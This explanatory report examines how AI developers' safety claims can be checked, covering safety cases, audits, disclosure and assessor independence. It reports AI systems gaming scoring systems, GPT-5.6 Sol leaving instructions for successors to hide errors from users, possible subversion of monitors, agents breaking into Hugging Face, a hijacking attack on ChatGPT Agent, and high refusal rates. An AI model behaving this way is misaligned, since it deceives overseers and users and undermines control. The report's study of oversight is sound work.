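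A claim about how an AI model behaves usually needs to include a rate. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, against 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is good evidence that Gemini cheats more than Astra in situations like these, but a hospital couldn't use it to determine how often Astra would cheat when handling its bills.

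OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for bad behavior, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Fixed tests let a developer compare one model with the next, but they cover only known problems. The agents can find new problems, but they don't show how often those problems happen in practice.

A developer may instead claim that a model behaves no worse than its predecessor. An assessor can check this by running the same tests on both. But if each new model is worse by too little for the tests to detect, every claim may pass while behavior declines over several generations.

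### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "Our model is safe against biological misuse" is hard for an outsider to check because it does not rule out any specific result, so the developer can explain away almost any bad one. If a student gets the model to explain how anthrax spreads, the developer can reply that textbooks explain it too. If an expert gets detailed help from a version without filters, the developer can reply that customers never see that version.

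To make the claim checkable, the developer has to name the model version, such as Model M 3.1, because it may release another one next month. It also has to give the configuration, because a model with web search may be more useful to an attacker than the same model without it. And it has to say which users the claim covers, since some developers give approved biologists weaker filters than the public gets.

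The remaining choices are the threshold, the period and the criteria. A checkable version might read:

> From March 1 to August 31, 2027, the publicly available version of Model M 3.1, with standard filters and web search on, stays within two limits. It gives usable help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 direct requests like those on a list that outside biologists wrote and the developer has not seen. Ten people experienced in defeating AI safeguards, working 40 hours each, find no method that gets usable answers to more than two of the list's 20 hardest questions. Three outside biologists judge which answers are usable, under rules they wrote before the test. The claim lapses if the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters.

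By the rule of three, an assessor needs about 3,000 direct requests with no usable answers to support the first limit with 95% confidence. If one request does get a usable answer, the total needed rises to about 4,750. The second limit shows only that 400 hours of skilled effort did not defeat the safeguards. It does not give a failure rate, and somebody with 4,000 hours might still succeed.

The rewritten claim is about the model's answers, but a legislator may care more about what people can do with them. OpenAI studied this for GPT-4 by randomly assigning half the participants to use the model and the internet, and the other half to use the internet and other non-AI sources. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in access to information about creating biological threats, too small to be conclusive. A checkable claim about such an effect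 would state before the trial how large a difference counts as dangerous.

Claims about the quality of a model's answers and claims about its effect on the people who use it need separate evidence. A model can do well on a test and still not help the person using it, and the reverse may also happen. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) gives the example of a randomized trial by METR in which programmers, contrary to expectations, took longer when they used AI tools.

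### The four claims at OpenAI

In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Both organizations call this subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI set out for Apollo to assess. In slightly plainer words, with a finding that would count against each, they are:

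1. Training did not encourage subversion. Training records in which a model earned higher rewards for hiding something from a monitor would count against this.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion. A single test that does would refute it, but a model that recognizes the tests may behave well only while it takes them.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI. One attempt in the company's records would be enough to refute this.
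4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. An assessor could deliberately get a model to work against its controls and see whether the monitors miss it.

These claims are much better than "our models are aligned" because each could turn out false. They also depend on one another. If OpenAI's monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, the lack of recorded attempts inside the company is weak evidence that there were none.

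The four sentences do not specify which models and period they cover, or how strong a "strong" test has to be. The agreement itself limits Apollo's access to specific models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The article also reports that during training, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. Whether this counts as subversion depends on how the term is defined, because the instructions concerned hiding things from users rather than from OpenAI. The two organizations should decide whether such cases count before Apollo sees the evidence.

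By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were arguing about the scope of the audit. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating one part of one model's training as the whole assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. If the scope stays as narrow as Meinke says, even a favorable result could not support a claim about OpenAI's "models" in general.

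### Joining claims in a safety case

No single claim can show that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For Model M, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public would not give anyone significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer could argue for this with four narrower claims:

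- The filters withstand attackers of a stated skill.
- Outsiders cannot steal the weights and run the model without filters.
- Only genuine researchers get the version with weaker filters.
- Staff close any newly discovered way around the filters within two days.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If a reader is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Adding claims like these makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it does not make the conclusion more certain. Evidence that the model has too little knowledge to be useful would make it more certain, because that evidence would support the main claim even if the filters failed.

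An assessor can also challenge the evidence for a claim. A low score on a deception test doesn't show that a model rarely deceives if the test can't detect deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out how well they capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

People can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod, and an outside firm had acted as independent adviser. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, partly because the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year service record was safe.

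### True findings that mislead about the company

An assessor can be right about one part of a company and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. During one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face. Readers would have learned little about that danger from a favorable report on the public version of ChatGPT. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes a broader approach. Participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat such assessments periodically instead of waiting for a product release.

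Configuration drift happens when the developer changes the system after the test. For example, the developer might loosen a filter because too many biology students complain about refusals. The model's name and weights stay the same, but the assessor's result no longer applies.

Brundage and colleagues use "non-compositional safety" to describe systems whose parts look safe separately but are dangerous together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. When its team combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. The attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

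A boundary mismatch means that a company protects its product well but leaves something more valuable poorly protected. A hospital might read a very favorable report on the security of customer accounts while the developer keeps the model's weights on a research server with weak security. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters praised in the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

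### Where criteria come from

Once an assessor knows how often a safeguard fails, somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. At present the developer often decides, in a safety framework that describes dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each level requires.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice depends less on any one company, because it requires all signatories to consider biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each company defines many of its own risk levels and decides how much risk it will accept.

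In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared the main company policies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU code. All three sources fully covered information security, but only the EU code fully covered deliberate misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems. None fully covered harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the state laws left them out. An assessor who relies only on these sources could therefore give a company a good report without asking how it affects vulnerable users.

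Technical standards can make some safety claims easier to check. The research institute RAND has described five levels of protection for model weights, from keeping out amateurs to resisting the most capable governments. A developer that claims to meet one of these levels gives an assessor much more to check than one that promises "industry-leading security".

Many companies also cite ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct problems. It does not specify which dangerous tasks a model must be unable to do or how many attacks its safeguards must withstand. The company also decides which of its activities the certificate covers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A buyer can conclude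 that Anthropic has a system for managing AI risks, but not that Claude resists biological misuse.

### When the company can change the criteria

A developer can meet its own policy by changing either its conduct or the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

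Suppose an assessor finds that Anthropic continued to develop a model without adequate safeguards while a rival was close behind. Under the old pledge, this would have refuted a claim that the company followed its policy, but under the new one it might not, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

OpenAI has changed its criteria too. In 2024 its Preparedness Framework tracked the risk that models could become dangerously persuasive, alongside risks from hacking, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in 2025, so an assessor who checked compliance with the framework after that would no longer have had to examine persuasion.

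Developers sometimes have good reasons to change their safety policies. They wrote the early versions before they knew what later models could do, and a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival move ahead. A ban on revisions would also keep mistakes in place. But a reader needs to know which version an assessor used. Aviation regulators usually fix the applicable rules when a company applies for certification. An AI assessor could similarly use the policy in force when testing began, then separately report any later change that would have altered the result.

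### Is it too early to assess AI?

OpenAI told NPR in November 2026 that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio. Chen and colleagues also think it is unclear what makes an evaluation good. Some people might conclude that assessment should wait. Without agreed criteria, two competent assessors can disagree about the same model because one is stricter, and a developer can hire the more lenient one. Early assessments may also entrench criteria as weak as those used at Jensen Farms.

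Without an industry standard, assessors have good reason not to certify a model as "safe", but they can still check a developer's specific claims, such as that a filter blocks the requests it is supposed to block or that the company ran a test before release. Underwriters Laboratories began testing products in 1894 and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. The earlier testing gave it more experience on which to base its standards.

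Brundage and colleagues accept that audits eventually need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. Until those exist, an assessor of Model M can report that the filters failed on one request in 2,000 and explain how hard the testers tried. Whether the model is safe enough for public release is a judgment, and the assessor should not present it as a test result.

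## What public information can and cannot settle

When a developer makes a falsifiable claim, an outsider can sometimes check it without permission. This is much cheaper than an assessment and leaves an assessor less to do.

### What anyone can check

A buyer can compare a developer's system card with its safety framework to see whether the company reports every test it promised, and on which version of the model. This can establish that a promised test is missing from the card. But the developer wrote both documents, so a complete system card shows only that the company says it ran the tests.

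Anyone with an account can also test the public product, but these tests are better for refuting claims than for supporting them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and tests of the public product cover neither. Outsiders can do much more with an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. For example, they can train away its refusals to find out what information it can provide.

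Public records of incidents are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A separate count by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The totals therefore depend heavily on what the collector includes. Neither count shows how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many times AI was used. Like the pilots' reports that NASA collects, these records are more useful for learning how failures happen than for estimating how often they do.

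### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, sets out what these large developers must publish:

- a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident
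- any material change to that framework, with a reason, within 30 days
- with each new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

The company must also follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith isn't a violation. A system card is more than advertising because the state can take the company to court over it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

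New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's publication rules, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly identical to California's. Neither law requires an outside audit, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts in New York did.

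Much of what developers must tell California and New York never reaches the public. Large developers normally send the states a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, and the states keep these summaries confidential. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these reports are exempt from public-records requests. Both states will publish a yearly summary without company names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

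The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. If California's summary lists no incidents, a buyer still can't conclude that there were no break-ins.

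### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. One indicator is whether the developer publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests.

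Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers searched public sources for information on the other six. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed the scores they disagreed on, then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
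| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. This edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it, but OpenAI and Anthropic had by then replaced the models it scored.

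The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced 55 of the indicators, left nine unchanged and added four companies, all with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the paper reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

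The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns a point for publishing an answer, and the researchers generally can't check whether the answer is true. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which may be the most useful result for someone checking a safety claim. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

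### The case that publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier AI. Their argument has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

**A small but important set of details would help attackers.** Developers already withhold information about how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Publishing every prompt in a biological test would earn a point in the index, but it would also give attackers ideas and let developers train on the questions, so a perfect transparency score is not always desirable. Overall results are safer to publish, because an attacker learns almost nothing about how to cause a failure from a failure rate of 1 in 200.

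**Some details are trade secrets or private data.** Customers' conversations are clearly private, and a developer's training methods may be worth billions to a rival. But companies disagree about how much they can safely reveal. IBM alone satisfied 95 of the 100 indicators, though it has less to lose than a company with a leading model. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly, so comparing them is fairer. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic did not, while Anthropic satisfied several that OpenAI missed. A developer needs a good reason to keep a detail secret if a close rival already publishes the same detail about its own model.

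Many details need expert reading, which is a reason to involve experts rather than to grant private access. A biologist can read a published test and explain it to everyone else. Finding the information can also take skill. When Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search, the agent found relevant material they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company.

**The company chooses what appears.** This is the strongest premise, because it applies even to information that is harmless and easy to understand. Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of dangerous requests. Its chance of refusing all 100 requests in a test is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the developer runs the test five times with different requests and publishes only the best result, its chance of having a perfect score to report rises to 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The published result is accurate, but readers can't know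 about the other four runs.

Medicine has had this problem for decades. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with what appeared in journals. About 94% of the published trials looked positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. American law now requires companies to register most drug trials in a public database and post the results, which makes a missing trial easier to notice. AI developers could similarly announce their tests in advance. This would reduce the problem without giving outsiders access to private records, but they would still need that access to rule out unannounced tests.

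The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that publication is not enough for claims that depend on secret evidence or on having all the evidence.

### Secret or merely awkward

Companies have a reason to overuse confidentiality, since it can also protect them from embarrassment. Under both state laws, a developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, along with material that could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This lets an investigator check the removals later, but nobody has to approve them beforehand.

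A useful test for whether information should stay secret is whether a stranger could use it to do harm that they couldn't do without it. The exact wording that gets a current model to help with a nerve agent should stay secret for this reason. Disclosing that testers found such wording in three hours, or that the company took two weeks to block it, would merely be awkward. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that awkward findings can be published without the dangerous details. It disclosed that an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening, which doesn't help a reader evade it.

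A trade secret protects the company rather than the public. There may still be good reasons to respect it, but a developer that withholds its training method for commercial reasons should not say it did so for safety.

Openness has also often improved security. Engineers secretly designed the cipher that protected early GSM mobile phone calls. Researchers reconstructed it in 1999 and soon published ways to break it. The US government instead chose a new encryption standard through a public contest, in which experts spent about two years attacking 15 designs. The winner, AES, is still widely used.

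The comparison with encryption only partly applies to AI. AES stays secure when everyone knows its design because its security depends on a secret key, which users can change. An AI filter has no such key, and nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen once they are public. The way companies handle software bugs is a closer model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI likewise described the attack on ChatGPT Agent after fixing the weaknesses.

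A third worry is that private assurance becomes an excuse to publish less, because a developer could answer every question by saying that an assessor has already looked. There is no good evidence that this has happened in AI, because assessors with deep access are too new. Financial auditing shows that it need not happen, since companies also have to publish the accounts that auditors give an opinion on. In food, buyers often saw little more than a score, and the score hid the problems at Jensen Farms.

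### How bank examiners keep secrets

Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors with bank examiners, who have handled confidential safety information for much longer. Some examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. They can read loan files and internal memos, question staff and order a bank to correct problems.

Regulators rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market changes, and give it an overall rating. Banks are not allowed to disclose their ratings, even good ones. In 2005, regulators reminded banks that this included disclosure to insurers, some of which had been asking for the ratings.

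Bank examiners keep their ratings secret mainly because publishing a bad one could make the bank fail. If customers hear that a bank is weak, they may all withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. Secrecy may also make bankers more candid with examiners.

The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, knew of problems at the bank more than a year before it failed in March 2023, according to its own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). In 2021, its examiners found weaknesses in how the bank planned for a cash shortage. In August 2022, they rated the bank's management less than satisfactory but still considered its access to cash satisfactory. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors were still working on an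 informal enforcement agreement that they had begun planning the previous summer.

Customers knew nothing about these warnings. On March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

If the examiners' warnings had been published, investors might have forced the bank to raise money while it still could. But most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so publication might instead have started the run sooner. The public already had the figures on the bank's bonds, from the notes to its accounts, but not the examiners' interpretation. The examiners had both and still acted too slowly, so better access to information would not have been enough on its own to save the bank.

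Publishing banks' weaknesses doesn't always cause a panic. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank and told ten banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors supplied most of the money. It helped that the government had promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

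Publishing test results helps only if the test is demanding. European regulators published results for 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Rising interest rates caused Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but the main scenarios in the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2023 tests assumed falling rates, and the bank would not have faced the test until 2024.

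Regulators keep bank ratings secret because publishing a poor one can harm the bank. This reason is much weaker for AI, because a filter doesn't get worse when customers read that it is weak, though some attackers may try harder. An AI assessor can therefore usually publish an overall judgment and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

American product-safety law shows how secrecy can harm the public without preventing any attack. The CPSC, the agency that handles recalls, must generally give a manufacturer at least 15 days to comment before releasing information that identifies it, and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. Stricter limits apply to what companies report about their own products. These rules protect companies from false accusations, but they can also delay warnings. In 2019, the CPSC accidentally sent Consumer Reports data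 that still included product names. The magazine used it to link an infant sleeper, the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, to at least 32 deaths, and Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million within days. The yearly summaries of AI incidents in California and New York will have a similar weakness, because buyers won't learn which developer had each incident.

### A rule for sorting claims

The kind of check a claim needs depends on whether the developer can publish the evidence without helping an attacker or exposing private data, and whether a reader can tell if any of the evidence is missing.

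If the evidence can be public and a reader can tell whether it is complete, publication can settle the claim. If the evidence has to stay secret, the claim needs an assessor. If the evidence can be public but a reader can't tell whether it is complete, the developer needs to publish the results and an assessor needs to check the developer's records for any left out.

| Claim | What it needs | Why |
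|---|---|---|
| We explained every change to our published framework within 30 days | Publication | Anyone can compare dated copies |
| The public version of Model M refuses these 500 published requests | Publication | Anyone can send the requests |
| Nobody outside the company has copied the weights | Assessor | The access records could help a thief |
| No model has tried to avoid our monitors during internal use | Assessor | The records contain private code and conversations |
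| The filters failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests in every test we ran | Both | A reader can't know how many tests the company ran |

The information that can be made public may change over time. While an attack on Model M's filters still works, only an assessor should see the method. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, it can publish the method and let anyone try the attack again.

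## Choosing the assessor and deciding who pays

When the evidence for a claim must stay private, someone has to choose which outsider sees it. In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses, and sometimes it also pays. Research on factories and bond ratings shows fairly well how much this can distort the result.

### The candidates

| Assessor | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
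| Government institutes | Strong on hacking, biology and national security | Often before release, if the developer agrees | No fees from developers, but open to political pressure | Large in Britain, small in the United States |
| Nonprofits | Deep, but usually in one or two fields | From a few days with a model to weeks inside the company | Depends on their donors, fees and free computing | Small teams |
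| Commercial firms | Strong on security or business controls, often newer to AI behavior | Sometimes close to an employee's | Weak if they also do other business with the developer | The largest can add staff quickly |
| Rival developers | Very strong | Mostly models that customers can already use | Weak, because they compete with the company | Large, but busy with their own models |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. It says its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they attacked it with their own algorithm.

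The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for CAISI's tasks. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year, though FedScoop quotes him as saying it needs closer to $100 million.

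Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but they need support from their own government, which can pay for good tests and then ignore the results. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI also played only a small part in the government's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

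Among the nonprofits, METR has grown fastest. Its first large grant, announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), was about $17 million. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR's website names at least 24 technical staff. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report.

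METR takes no fees from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market price for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on its findings, as well as separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation.

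SecureBio specializes in biology, while Transluce studies model behavior and the tests that measure it. A claim that covers both biology and deception may therefore need more than one assessor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do well.

Commercial firms range from small specialists, such as Irregular and Gray Swan, to the consulting company Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture for what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so an unfavorable report could hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. The two companies' press releases did not mention this conflict, which resembles the one Andersen had as both auditor and consultant to Enron.

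Rival developers know the most about how models fail. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Rivals can evidently criticize each other in public, but neither company examined the other's training records or unreleased models, and neither seems likely to allow that. Rivals that test each other regularly may also become lenient, because each expects to be tested by the other.

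### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose and paid

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

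Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the state regulator. They used all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, picked about half at random, and made four changes for that half:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
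- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, without telling anyone in advance.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of those plants, which showed how honest their auditors were.

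The auditors often reported false readings. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only a fifth of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

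Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. But the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

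The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors can still win business by being known as lenient if plants choose them, and a plant can pay its assigned auditor to underreport pollution if nobody repeats the measurements.

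An AI assessor's work is often easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a second team can put the same questions to the same version of a model. Judgments such as whether a company's managers take warnings seriously are harder to repeat. Honest reports may change the behavior of AI developers less than that of factories in Gujarat, because few authorities can punish a developer for a bad result the way the state's regulator could punish a factory.

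### Bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its competitor S&P did the same in 1974. The four-year gap let researchers compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

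This is good evidence that the source of payment changed the ratings, because anything that affected all bonds should have affected Moody's ratings as well. It is less clear whether the change made the ratings worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and argues that the higher ratings contained more information. Perhaps companies told more to an agency they were paying.

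Both effects could be real. An AI developer may likewise show more to an assessor it has hired, and the assessor may interpret what it sees more favorably. The Gujarat trial is more useful here because the engineers' measurements showed which reports were false.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 developers ask for an assessment against the same criteria, and 20 don't comply. Every assessor passes 95% of the compliant developers, which is 76 of the 80. The assessors differ only in how many of the 20 that don't comply they pass.

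| How the developer gets its pass | Compliant developers that pass | Non-compliant developers that pass | Chance that a developer with a pass is non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict assessor, which passes 10% of non-compliant developers | 76 | 2 | 2 ÷ 78, or about 3% |
| A lenient assessor, which passes 80% of them | 76 | 16 | 16 ÷ 92, or about 17% |
| Up to three strict assessors, until one gives a pass | 80 | 5.4 | 5.4 ÷ 85.4, or about 6% |

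Without an assessment, a buyer would put the chance of non-compliance at 20%. A pass from the lenient assessor lowers this only to 17%, so it is hardly worth paying for.

The third row shows why it matters who chooses the assessor, even if every assessor is strict. A non-compliant developer that can try three assessors has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting a pass from at least one, if the assessors' mistakes are independent. If the developer doesn't have to disclose the failures, a buyer sees only the pass.

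A compliant developer is equally likely to pass with either kind of assessor, so it can't tell from its own result which kind it hired. The two kinds differ in their overall pass rates, 78% against 92%, but a high rate could also mean that an assessor has unusually careful clients. The best way to find out is to have someone else repeat some of the assessor's work.

The results from Gujarat allow a similar calculation. Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, and about 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance, so about a third of the readings reported as compliant were actually over the limit. Under the new system, this share fell to about 8%. Both figures assume that auditors did not wrongly report compliant readings as violations.

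### Five ways to pay

**The developer pays.** This is the simplest arrangement, and funding grows with the amount of work. Apollo argues that a healthy field needs fair payment, and a nonprofit that depends on donations may not be able to assess every new model. Apollo's rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular finding, but the developer can still hire a different assessor next time. The threat of losing that business matters more when the developer provides a larger share of the assessor's income.

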